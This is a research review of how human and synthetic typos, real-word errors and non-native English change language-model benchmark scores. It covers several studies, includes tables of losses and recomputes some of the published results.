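People were not much better than the models at predicting a user's next message. Twelve volunteers wrote the next message for some of the same conversations, and their messages were closer to the real ones than the models' were in grammar, but not in vocabulary, meaning or style. One message is weak evidence of how someone will write the next, so even a simulator that wrote exactly like a human would fail to predict many individual typos. But a simulator can realistically reproduce how often a group of users makes each kind of error.

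Ivey and colleagues also found that models imitated people better when the person's first message resembled a model's writing. This is a problem for robustness tests, because the users who write least like a model probably include many of the careless typists the tests are meant to represent.

### When clean typing gives a simulator away

The lack of human errors can be easy to notice in simulated customer-service conversations. For *TRACER*, judges tried to pick the real conversation from pairs in which one had a real customer of a mobile app and the other a simulated customer. They were right in more than 98% of cases when a general-purpose model played the customer. They marked a "lack of human imperfection" as a reason in 94% to 99% of the conversations by three prompted models.

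The figure was 12% for a model trained on real customers' messages. It fell to 3% after further training to make whole conversations develop as real ones do, and the judges then picked the real customer 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Most of the improvement in imperfection therefore came before the further training, when the model learned to write like real customers.

The label behind these percentages covers fillers, colloquial expressions and overly perfect punctuation as well as typos, so the percentages are not typo counts. The judges' instructions, like those for the MulTypo ratings, also told people what to look for by naming typing errors as a sign of a human. Even though judges no longer notice a lack of errors, the simulator may still make too many or too few.

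*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison from a small experiment. The researchers put 17 people, along with agents based on four open models, into anonymous group chats of four. After three minutes, everyone had to say who was human. A spelling checker found errors in about twice as many of the people's messages as of the models'. The researchers had expanded common abbreviations and excluded frequent slang, so deliberate short forms should account for less of the difference than they would in a raw count.

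The difference per word was probably larger. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, and the models wrote more than three times as many. If people made errors in twice as many messages with a third of the words, their error rate per word was roughly six times as high. The true ratio could be higher, because the spell checker also flags correct words missing from its dictionary, which raises both counts and shrinks the ratio between them. The models also differed a lot from one another, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had spelling errors in almost as many messages as people did.

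The experiment supports the RealSim result that most prompted models produce text with too few typing errors. However, its 17 participants can't represent chatbot users, and quick messages in a group game differ from requests to an assistant.

### Errors by language, device and turn

No published count of typos in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or a newer chat log appears to separate languages, devices or turns. Nobody seems to have classified the errors in these logs into slips, misspellings and deliberate short forms either. The RealSim count combines all of these and covers only English.

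WildChat has much of the information that such a count would need. It gives the language of each turn, the order of the messages and the country of the user's IP address. It also includes browser data that could help separate phones from computers. That would be useful because volunteers in Palin and colleagues' typing test left about twice as many errors on phones as Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers left on computers. Nobody knows whether the same is true when people write their own questions to a chatbot.

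Simulated conversations often assume that a user types equally carelessly throughout, because the persona's instructions usually stay the same. Counting errors by turn in chat logs would test this assumption. Real users might take more care with their first request than with a quick follow-up such as "shorter pls", and they might also write more carefully after the assistant misunderstands them.

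The RealSim conversations would be a practical place to start because they are public. They contain about 7,000 user messages and 150,000 words. Annotators could correct the messages by hand, mark which forms look deliberate, and measure how many of LanguageTool's flags were real errors and how many errors it missed.

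## Whether random noise overstates the loss

A test with random typos can overstate the loss for real users, either because it contains more errors than users make or because each error does more damage than a real one. A tester can fix the first problem by lowering the perturbation rate, but the second requires a different noise generator.

Many tests clearly add more errors than real users make. Kodavali and Singh's mildest setting has about 15 times the rate of spelling errors in Yahoo Answers posts. It is harder to establish whether each random error also does more harm than a real one, because that requires testing the same model on both kinds.

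### Separating rate from kind

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test on four question-answering models that predate today's chat assistants. Each model received a question and a Wikipedia passage and had to find the answer in the passage. In the synthetic version of the 1,190 questions, each word had a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by its left or right neighbour on the keyboard. For the human version, three annotators retyped the questions. They could see the original question but not what they were typing, so they couldn't correct their slips.

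One question was "What has a Lama determined to do?" The program turned it into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?", and an annotator typed "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" Only the program misspelled "Lama", the name the question is about.

The word error rate was 23.93% for the synthetic questions and 7.42% for the retyped ones. The table shows how much each model's F1 score fell. F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

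| Model | Clean F1 | Loss, keyboard noise | Loss, retyped by people | Ratio of losses | Ratio left after adjusting for rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 14.18 | 3.63 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 11.58 | 2.06 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 11.02 | 2.82 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 7.45 | 1.05 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

BERT's score fell to 73.64 with synthetic typos and to 81.84 with human ones, so the loss from synthetic typos was 3.9 times as large. But the synthetic questions had 3.2 times as many wrong words (23.93/7.42). If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong words, the higher rate explains a factor of 3.2 and the kind of error explains the remaining factor of about 1.2 (3.9/3.2), so most of the overstatement for BERT came from the number of typos.

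The remaining factor is larger for RoBERTa, at 2.2, but less certain. RoBERTa lost only 1.05 points on the retyped questions, equivalent to about 12 of the 1,190 answers, so a few answers either way would change the ratio a lot.

The calculation also depends on the loss being proportional to the error rate. If the loss accelerates as errors accumulate, as it did in Okewunmi and colleagues' Yorùbá study, the rate explains more of the difference. For BERT, the rate would explain all of it if the loss grew as the rate to the power of 1.16, which is only slightly different from proportional growth. For RoBERTa, the power would have to be 1.67.

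Counting characters instead of words has the opposite effect. The synthetic questions had errors in 4.11% of characters and the retyped ones in 1.78%, a ratio of 2.3. This leaves a factor of 1.7 unexplained for BERT and 3.1 for RoBERTa. The annotators made about 40% more character errors per wrong word than the program did, but each of their wrong words did less harm. Some of their errors, such as the extra capital in "WHat", were probably harmless.

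The errors in the retyped questions also differ from those users make. Ravichander and colleagues showed annotators the text so that they would not misspell names they didn't know, which removes a kind of error that users make. They also hid what the annotators were typing, which kept slips that users would have noticed and fixed. The first bias lowers the number of errors and the second raises it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

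Synthetic noise doesn't always overstate the loss. Ravichander and colleagues also passed the questions through a speech recogniser. BERT lost 7.6 points when a synthetic voice read the questions aloud and 17.5 points when people did, because the recogniser transcribed the idealised synthetic speech more accurately. With synthetic typos, the tester can set the error rate as high as they like.

The same study shows that some kinds of change do far less damage than others. Translating the questions into German and back gave a higher word error rate (29.36%) than the keyboard noise, but BERT lost only 5.6 points, about half as many as with the keyboard noise. A reworded question still consists of real words and usually keeps its meaning.

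### Comparing typos at the same rate

Holding the rate fixed avoids the need to assume a shape for the degradation curve. Zhao and colleagues did this by comparing MulTypo with the baseline from their naturalness ratings, which ignores the keyboard. Both corrupted 10%, 40% or 70% of words in five kinds of task:

- XNLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another
- Belebele, a reading comprehension test
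- MMMLU, a set of exam questions
- MGSM, a set of school maths problems
- Flores200, a translation test

On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the baseline's typos tended to do more harm. The difference was statistically significant at all three rates for reading comprehension and maths, only at 70% for translation, and at no rate for XNLI or the exam questions. The kind of typo therefore seems to matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

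Zhao and colleagues ran a second comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in English, German, French and Hindi. They added a third kind of noise, using errors copied from WikiTypo, a list of Wikipedia edits by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The next table shows maths separately from the other four tasks, for which it gives simple averages of the published scores. These averages are only a rough summary, because the translation score is on a different scale from the accuracies.

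| Noise | Maths, 10% | Maths, 40% | Maths, 70% | Other tasks, 10% | Other tasks, 40% | Other tasks, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no keyboard map | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 37.9 |
| Copied Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 50.9 | 44.0 | 36.1 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Outside maths, scores with MulTypo were about two points higher than with the baseline at the two lower rates. In maths the gap was 7 points at 10% and 27 points at 70%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models do better with MulTypo's errors because those errors resemble human ones, but the gap in maths may have a simpler cause. MulTypo never changes digits or number words. If the baseline does, it can turn a problem into a different one, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues say only that the baseline ignores the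 keyboard, so it may protect numbers too, but the gap is large enough to justify checking.

The copied edits are the only errors in this comparison that people made. Outside maths, they did about as much harm as the baseline at 10% and 40%, and slightly more at 70%. They gave a lower score than the baseline in seven of the 15 combinations of task and rate. In the published scores, MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 combinations and fell between the other two in only two, although Zhao and colleagues describe its damage as generally in between.

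If the copied edits represented users' errors, random noise would give roughly the right loss outside maths, and MulTypo would understate it. But some WikiTypo edits change a word's meaning, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and all of them lose their original context, so they may do more harm than users' typical errors. Gaps in the list may also have made the actual rate lower than the stated one. The comparison shows that MulTypo is usually milder than the baseline, but it doesn't show which is closer to the loss from real typing.

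### Losses by task and model size

Zhao and colleagues also used MulTypo to measure losses in 18 open models from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. Robustness varied a lot by task. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' accuracy was nearly unchanged on XNLI but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. Maths accuracy fell more at higher typo rates. For the Gemma models trained to follow instructions, it dropped from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words had typos.

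The next table gives the relative loss when 10% of words contain typos, averaged over tasks and languages, for the model versions trained to follow instructions. The losses in brackets are in points, calculated from the published scores. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
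| Qwen (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their score than the smallest ones, but the Qwen models did not follow this trend. Within the Gemma and OLMo families, the small and large models lost almost the same number of points. The large models' relative loss was smaller because they started from a much higher score. Someone who wants to know how many more answers typos will spoil needs the loss in points.

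Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores but didn't make it more robust, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt. Nearly all the Qwen models also became less accurate as the rate rose on a harder test, competition maths problems from AIME. That test has only 60 problems per language, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points.

The loss varies widely between languages. At 10% noise, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Gemma's English score rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5, which suggests that its true loss in English was small enough to be offset by random variation in the scores. A loss averaged over many languages is therefore a poor estimate of the loss for English-speaking users.

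The position of the typos may also inflate these losses. Zhao and colleagues kept the task instructions clean but allowed typos in every other part of a test item, including the reading passage and the answer choices. Someone who asks an assistant about a document would normally paste the document rather than type it. Even if 10% were the right rate for the question, applying it to a long passage can add dozens of typos that no user would make.

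### Errors made with Japanese input software

Many users type Japanese by spelling the sounds of a word in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor converts to Japanese characters, so one wrong key can change several characters.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) used a program to imitate five errors that can occur in this process. They tested 11 open models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions from three Japanese benchmarks, and corrupted only the question text. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

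| Error | Example | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% | – |
| Wrong key | "nosetu" for "noseru" | 54.2% | −6.7 |
| Keys in the wrong order | "sanak" for "sanka" | 56.2% | −4.7 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "oxidation" for "participation", both "sanka" | 60.5% | −0.4 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" turned partly into Japanese characters | 60.9% | 0.0 |
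| Wide letters or digits | "AI" in characters twice as wide | 61.0% | +0.1 |

The five tests probably changed very different amounts of text, which may explain part of why random wrong keys did many times more damage than errors in choosing or converting words. Mibayashi and Ohshima aimed to corrupt 10% of the eligible characters or words, with at least one error in every question that contained any. Only words in sets they defined in advance were eligible for same-sound errors, and the last two error types affected only Latin letters and digits, so questions without such text stayed unchanged in those tests.

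The scores on one of the benchmarks, JCommonsenseQA, suggest that this happened often. With wide letters and digits, seven of the 11 models got the same score as on the clean questions, and the others differed by one or two answers out of 128. Same-sound errors changed no model's score by more than one answer. Wrong keys, which can affect almost any question, lowered scores by an average of 11.7 points, or about 15 answers. The most likely explanation is that most of the questions contained nothing for the other generators to change.

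The wrong-key errors also aren't random characters of the kind used in English tests. The program replaces a vowel with a random vowel or a consonant with a random consonant, regardless of which keys are adjacent, and then converts the result into Japanese characters. The output often contains obvious nonsense, which a user would probably notice on the screen and fix before sending. A same-sound error produces a real word and is easier to miss. The errors that reduce performance the most in this test may therefore be among those that users are least likely to leave in.

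The published averages also contain a mistake. The table lists an average accuracy of 49.4% for wrong keys on the exam benchmark, JMMLU, but the 11 models' scores average 52.1%, which is consistent with the overall result of 54.2%. The loss on that benchmark is therefore 4.2 points rather than 6.9.

Small differences for single models are weak evidence here, because one reasoning model scored 3.7 points higher with the wide letters and digits, which should not make questions easier to answer.

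### Errors in the instructions for a translation

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, found that random errors did the most harm of the seven types they compared. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to translate 500 short texts in each of three language pairs. They put errors only in the English instructions, and left the names of the two languages and the text to be translated clean. They generated all the errors with rules or a language model, basing some on Vivian Cook's 1997 classification of the spelling errors of native and second-language writers.

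For each type of error, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the corrupted instruction was to the original, and correlated this similarity with translation quality. A high correlation means that quality reliably falls as the instruction's meaning moves away from the original. The correlation was 0.77 for what they call uniform errors, 0.49 for spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. They suggest that models are more robust to realistic errors because the training data contained such errors.

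However, phonetic errors such as "follouing lajn" for "following line" had a correlation of 0.75, almost as high as that of random errors. Phonetic errors are also meant to be realistic, since they imitate beginners who spell English words by sound, as they would in their own language. So the results don't show a clear split between harmful random errors and harmless human-like ones.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.49 may also come from the amount of noise. The uniform errors used a probability of up to 1 per character, while the spelling errors stopped at 0.4, the highest value that Schmidtová and colleagues considered natural. A wider range of noise raises a correlation even if each error does the same damage, because the errors then account for more of the variation in quality.

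A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A correlation of 0.49 means that similarity explains 0.49², or 24%, of the variation in quality and leaves 76% unexplained, a ratio of 0.316. If the range becomes 2.5 times as wide and the same straight-line relationship holds, the explained variation grows by a factor of 2.5², or 6.25, and the ratio rises to 1.97. The new correlation is

√(1.97 / 2.97) = 0.81

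That is higher than the 0.77 for the uniform errors. The calculation assumes that similarity falls in proportion to p and that the other variation stays the same, which may not be true. But it shows that the difference in range alone could produce a gap this large. A fairer comparison would use only uniform errors with p up to 0.4 and report how much quality falls at each level of similarity.

The two types of error also overlap. The "uniform" errors are mostly keyboard slips, in which letters are dropped, doubled, swapped or replaced with neighbouring keys. The generator for spelling errors adds the same slips, as well as confusing vowels and doubling consonants. The comparison is therefore between slips alone and slips mixed with misspellings.

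One of the four instructions also accounts for much of the gap. It was short ("Translate this from", followed by the languages), and its correlation for spelling errors was −0.01. The other three instructions had an average correlation of 0.65 for spelling errors and 0.80 for uniform errors, though one of them had a higher correlation for spelling errors than for uniform errors.

A lower quality score often did not mean a worse translation. When Schmidtová and colleagues read samples of the output, they found that most models' translations stayed much the same as the errors increased. The scores fell mainly because models added text around the translation, such as an introductory phrase, the source sentence or a repetition of the instruction. A reader could ignore these additions, but the automatic score counted them as errors. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because it added less text, so a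 lower score was more likely to reflect a worse translation.

Models frequently produced valid translations even with p at 0.7 or more, when people can no longer read the instruction. They could infer the task from the language names and the text itself. Users can also make typos in those parts, so this test doesn't show how well models translate carelessly typed messages.

### Whether the amount matters more than the kind

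Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise mattered far more than the mix of error types, which seems to conflict with these results. They measured error profiles in corrected essays and web discussions, generated errors with the same frequencies, and scaled the amount up or down. In tasks such as grammatical analysis, finding names and translation, the relative loss grew roughly in proportion to the token edit rate, up to a rate of 30%. This relationship was similar for different groups of writers, although the groups made different kinds of errors.

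But they compared one human-like mix of errors with another and never tested uniform noise. Native Czech speakers and learners of Czech may make errors in different proportions, but both leave out diacritics, confuse letters and choose wrong endings. Even if these mixes do similar damage, random letters could still do more damage. The test profile for native speakers also had a token edit rate of 6.4%, compared with 27.1% for learners, and this fourfold difference in the number of errors could easily outweigh a smaller difference in the kinds of errors.

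The other experiments fit this reading, since the amount of noise mattered more than the kind in both, though the kind still had some effect. In the NoiseQA results, the rate accounts for a factor of 3.2 and the kind for a factor of 1.2 to 2.2, if the loss is proportional to the share of wrong words. In the Gemma comparison, raising MulTypo's rate from 10% to 40% of words lowered scores outside maths by 7.0 points, while switching from MulTypo to the baseline at 40% lowered them by only 1.9. Maths is the exception, with a gap of 16.7 points between the two kinds at 40%, but that gap may come from altered numbers.

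Náplava and colleagues also found exceptions, where one kind of error removed a clue that the task depends on. Capital letters help a program find names in English, and putting the whole text in lower case cut the F1 score for this task from 91.7 to 49.0. The score fell less in German, from 82.7 to 73.6, where every noun has a capital and capitals are therefore a weaker clue to names. Removing all diacritics from Czech text lowered translation quality by about 10 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Random letter changes would not reproduce either effect, so they can also understate the loss.

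The models in these tests date from 2021 or earlier. It is unclear whether the straight-line relationship holds for current assistants, whose answers may not change until the input contains many errors.

Náplava and colleagues also measured the loss from natural errors, using 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into the translation website Reverso and manually corrected versions of them. A translation model trained on clean text scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, a loss of 7.6 points. After training on human-like synthetic noise, the model lost 3.5 points.

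These sentences would allow a direct test of whether random noise overstates the loss. A program could count the users' edits in each sentence, add the same number of random edits to the corrected version, and translate the result with the same model. The sentence and the number of edits would be the same, so any difference from the 7.6-point loss would come from the kind and position of the errors. Náplava and colleagues did not run this comparison.

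### Why unfamiliar typos might do more harm

Zhao et al. and Schmidtová et al. offer the same explanation for why random errors should be worse, though neither group tested it. Models learn from human-written text, which contains many typical human errors but few random ones. A model may have seen "definately" often enough to treat it as "definitely", but it has probably never seen "defwinitely".

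The way models read text makes the idea plausible. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which the model reads as a single token. An accidental extra "e" turns it into "youneg", which splits into two tokens, "you" and "neg". The model then has to work out the word from two pieces that usually mean something else. A common misspelling may also split into pieces, but the model has had more chances to learn what those pieces mean together.

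Tsuji and colleagues tested how well models recover from such errors. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), keeping only definitions that a model could solve without typos. Then they inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer, which should be close to the worst place for a single typo. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to 93% with 9 billion and to 95% with 27 billion. Even the smallest of these models could usually repair an unfamiliar typo in an important word.

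They also separated the effect of the typo from the effect of the extra tokens. For each typo, they split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the typo had, such as "y" and "oung". Some of the model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, responded more strongly to the typo than to either the clean word or the split one. This suggests that the unusual split is only part of the difficulty a typo causes for a model.

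Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos lowered the smallest model's accuracy on typos from 86% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean text from 100% to 84%. These neurons therefore seem to help process words in general rather than act as a separate spelling corrector.

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use both the neighbouring pieces and the wider context to repair typos. If so, damage could grow faster than the noise, because heavy noise also removes the context needed to repair each word. This may help explain why comprehension fell so steeply in the Yorùbá study. Náplava and colleagues instead found that damage grew roughly linearly up to 30% of tokens, but they tested different models and milder errors.

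The evidence for the role of training data is mixed. If familiarity were the main factor, the copied Wikipedia edits should have done clearly less harm than the baseline's random edits. They did in maths, but barely in the other tasks. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since many of the copied errors were in the wrong context or changed the meaning. A better test would compare common and rare misspellings of the same words in the same sentences, using misspellings that split into the same number of tokens.

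### When typos seem to improve a model

Typos can also change the form of an answer, so a change in the score from a grading program may not reflect a change in ability. In a 2026 experiment, researchers added typos to the programming tasks in BigCodeBench and gave them to several versions of Claude. As the typo rate rose to 16% (apparently of characters), accuracy fell by 9% for Claude Opus but rose by 22% for Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

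Haiku's answers became shorter when the text was garbled, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that garbling made it try harder, as difficult fonts are said to do for human readers. Small models from other companies showed no improvement, and Haiku got worse with typos on two other benchmarks.

Haiku's score improved with more typos because of the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program graded only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer of its solutions. When the researchers graded every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing only the grading raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a far larger difference than most of the losses that robustness tests report.

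The same problem can make typos look more harmful than they are. The extra text in the translation study lowered scores even though most of the translations were sound. In the MulTypo tests, Zhao and colleagues capped answers to maths problems at 200 tokens. If typos lead a model to comment on the question or restate it, the cap may cut off the solution before the final number. Counting how often the grader finds no answer, separately for clean and corrupted questions, would show how much of a loss comes from the format.

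The Claude experiment also suggests that high typo rates cause much of the measured loss. Its researchers put the human typo rate at about 3% and found the models mostly robust up to that level, with larger changes at higher rates. However, they generated the typos with a program designed to imitate human typing and did not compare them with random ones.

No published test appears to compare random and human-like typos on the strongest models of late 2026. If these models lose very little from typical typos, the comparison will need far more questions than the older tests used. Suppose human typos change the result on 24 of 1,190 questions, 18 for the worse and 6 for the better. The loss is then one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 points. If random typos at the same rate caused a loss of 1.5 points, a test of this size could not show whether they did more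 harm.

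## What character noise leaves out

Even if each random typo does more harm than a human one, a test can still understate how much performance drops for real users. Most noise generators only change letters, and many leave the most important words alone. Users also type the wrong word, make several kinds of mistakes in one message, and phrase things in ways that no benchmark question does.

### Real-word errors

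A typo that produces a real word can do more harm than one that produces a non-word, even though the text looks cleaner. Suppose a parent means to write "My son can not eat nuts" but types "now" instead of "not". The sentence is still correct English but has the opposite meaning, and the model can detect the error only if another part of the message contradicts it, for example by mentioning an allergy. A non-word such as "nto" would split into unusual tokens, giving the model a sign that something is wrong.

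Random noise seems to produce these errors rarely, since most random strings of letters are not words. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* (1997) describes a calculation by Peterson that seems to support this. With an alphabet of 26 letters, a hyphen and an apostrophe, an n-letter word has n possible deletions, 28(n + 1) insertions, 27n substitutions and n − 1 transpositions, or 57n + 27 possible errors in total. A list of 369,546 words gave about 205 million errors, only 0.5% of which were valid words.

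But this percentage gives a rare word as much weight as "the", and typos are much more likely to turn short, common words into other words. When Peterson weighted the words by how often people use them, the expected share of real-word errors in running text rose to as much as 16%.

Agirre, Gojenola and colleagues (1998), in *Towards a single proposal in spelling correction*, found an even higher share of real-word errors. Their program applied the same four edits at random to 505 English sentences, making about one error per 20 words, and 23.5% of the errors were real words. The mix of edits may explain the difference. Peterson counted every possible error once, so his figure mostly reflects insertions and substitutions, which are far more numerous. If Agirre and colleagues' program used all four edits equally often, a much larger share of its errors were deletions, which often leave a valid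 word; deleting a random letter from "the", for example, gives "he" one time in three.

Uniform noise produces real-word errors, at least when it makes one edit per word and includes short words. Generators that skip short words or change several letters in a word should produce fewer of these errors. The random-character tool in nlpaug does both by default.

Agirre and colleagues also worked with magazine text that contained genuine errors. They did not count the real-word errors in it, but they expected a similar percentage. The share could be much higher in messages written with a spell checker, because checkers mostly flag non-words. If 23.5 of every 100 errors are real words and the writer fixes 80% of the others, 15.3 non-words remain, and real-word errors make up 61% of the errors the model receives. Autocorrection can add more real-word errors, since it sometimes replaces a non-word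 with the wrong valid word, as *Correcting Real-Word Spelling Errors* (2023) points out.

Character noise and people also tend to produce different kinds of real-word errors. Typing "he" for "the" usually breaks the grammar, which helps a model detect the error. People also confuse words that sound alike, and the sentence may still be grammatical. But common confusions such as "their" for "there" appear many times in training data, so models may correct them easily.

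In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) directly compared typos with homophone substitutions. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for medical text. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about medical notes. Typos lowered the score by more than 5% in nine of 24 combinations of model, task and noise level, and homophones did so in seven. The difference was not statistically significant, although homophones did more harm than typos in question answering.

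This is weak evidence that real-word errors are harmless. The noise levels ranged from 10% to 50% for typos but only 10% to 30% for homophones. The program also took the first homophone an online word finder suggested, and in the published example it changed "did" to "deed" and "in" to "inn". People would rarely make these substitutions. Both also break the grammar of the sentence, which makes them easier for a model to detect than substitutions that keep it grammatical.

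### Words that generators protect

Many generators spare certain words so that the task stays answerable. MulTypo never changes numbers, and Zhao and colleagues kept the task instructions clean when they used it. Schmidtová and colleagues corrupted the instructions but protected the language names and the text to be translated. Joshi and colleagues' program was meant to alter only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which spares numbers written in digits. But real users can make mistakes anywhere. A patient may misspell a drug name such as "voxelotor", or type "50 mg" instead of "500 mg".

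The usual defence of keeping digits intact is that altering a number changes the question. This is a good reason to do so in an accuracy test.

But it does not justify protecting everything on the list. "Thre hundred" still means 300, and a misspelled drug name still refers to the same drug unless the misspelling matches another drug's name. Wrong quantities matter to users even though they don't fit an accuracy test. A separate test could give the model an implausible dose and check whether it flags the number before answering.

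The clearest evidence that it matters which word a typo falls on comes from an audio system, not a chatbot. *Textraction* (Eisenberg, Gannot and Chazan, 2026) describes a model that extracts sounds from a recording according to a written request, such as to keep the loud man and remove the barking dog. The researchers inserted synthetic typos into the requests for 200 simulated scenes per task. One test put typos in random words, another in every instruction word, such as "keep" or "remove", and a third in all the remaining words, which the paper calls description words.

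The table shows the loss in decibels (dB), based on how closely the output matches the requested sound. In the attribute tasks, the request describes the sounds to keep or remove. In the position task, it gives the wanted speaker's location. In the clean-up tasks, the model always has to keep the only speaker and remove the background noise.

| Task | Clean score | Loss, 25% of words at random | Loss, every instruction word | Loss, every description word |
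|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, one microphone | 9.9 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Attributes, two microphones | 9.8 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| Position | 8.7 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Clean-up, one microphone | 16.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Clean-up, two microphones | 17.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Typos in the instruction words caused a loss of 6 to 7 dB in the attribute tasks, where "keep" and "remove" determine the correct output. A loss of 7.2 dB means about five times as much unwanted sound relative to the requested sound. The same kind of typos caused a loss of less than 1 dB in the other tasks, where the instruction word doesn't affect the correct output.

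Misspelling description words did the most damage in total, but requests contained four times as many of them as instruction words (8.8 on average, compared with 2.2). In the attribute tasks, each misspelled instruction word did more than twice as much damage as each misspelled description word, if the average word counts are similar across tasks. Placing typos at random would therefore understate the damage for users who tend to mistype "remove" and overstate it for users who only mistype "the".

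These figures probably exaggerate what would happen with an assistant. The part of the model that reads the request has only 33 million parameters, and a large language model should have little trouble with "remvoe the barking dog".

The evidence from medical text is less clear. In Joshi and colleagues' study, scores tended to fall as medical terms made up more of the altered words, but the pattern varied between settings. Errors in important words sometimes improved results. One model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as describing a tumour, while the benchmark labelled it as a disease of the digestive system. With errors in words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the benchmark's label. Both answers are medically reasonable, so the improvement comes from how the benchmark labels the abstract.

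### Typos in non-native English

A typo test usually starts from fluent English, but many users write in a second language and also make typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the performance losses from non-native English and from typos add up when the two occur together. They gave four models four versions of each question from six benchmarks: the clean original, the original with typos, a rewrite in non-native English, and that rewrite with typos.

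Neither kind of error came from real users. A program called Trans-EnV rewrote the questions with grammar rules for speakers of eight languages, and MulTypo added typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of words. For each model, Liu and colleagues calculated

interaction = (loss from non-native English + loss from typos) − loss from both

A positive result means the combined loss is smaller than the sum. The table shows the losses, in percentage points, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies and averaged over the eight languages.

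| Model | Non-native English only | Typos only, 10% | Both, 10% | Typos only, 70% | Both, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 16.9 | 6.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.7 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 27.0 |

The combined loss is always larger than either loss alone and usually a little smaller than their sum. Some shortfall is expected, since a question the model already gets wrong because of its wording can't be lost again to a typo. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap between the combined loss and the sum averaged only 0.1 points.

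Only LLaMA's combined loss on MMLU is far below the sum of its separate losses, and that result depends heavily on its clean score. The interaction equals the clean score minus the two scores with one kind of error, plus the score with both, so a clean score that is too high raises the interaction by the same amount. LLaMA's published clean score, 69.2%, is identical to Qwen's. This may be a coincidence, but the score is worth checking because typos in 10% of words supposedly lowered LLaMA's score by 10.5 points in clean English and only 0.9 in non-native English.

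The result for ChatGPT also needs correcting. Liu and colleagues report an interaction of about 10.8 points on MMLU, but the average interaction calculated from their published accuracies is almost exactly zero.

The pattern is less consistent for open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers in a conversation, the combined loss exceeded the sum by an average of 0.21 for ChatGPT (clean score 4.40) and 0.15 for DeepSeek (clean score 4.11). Qwen's combined loss was 0.12 smaller than the sum. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares each answer with a reference answer, all four models lost slightly more than the sum. A tester therefore can't reliably predict the combined loss by measuring the two kinds of error separately.

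For a typo test, the size of the losses matters more than the interaction. ChatGPT lost 0.8 points on MMLU with typos in 10% of words, and 15.3 points with non-native wording. Typos lowered scores more than non-native wording did on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, but the only available comparison has typos in 70% of words, and hardly anyone makes that many.

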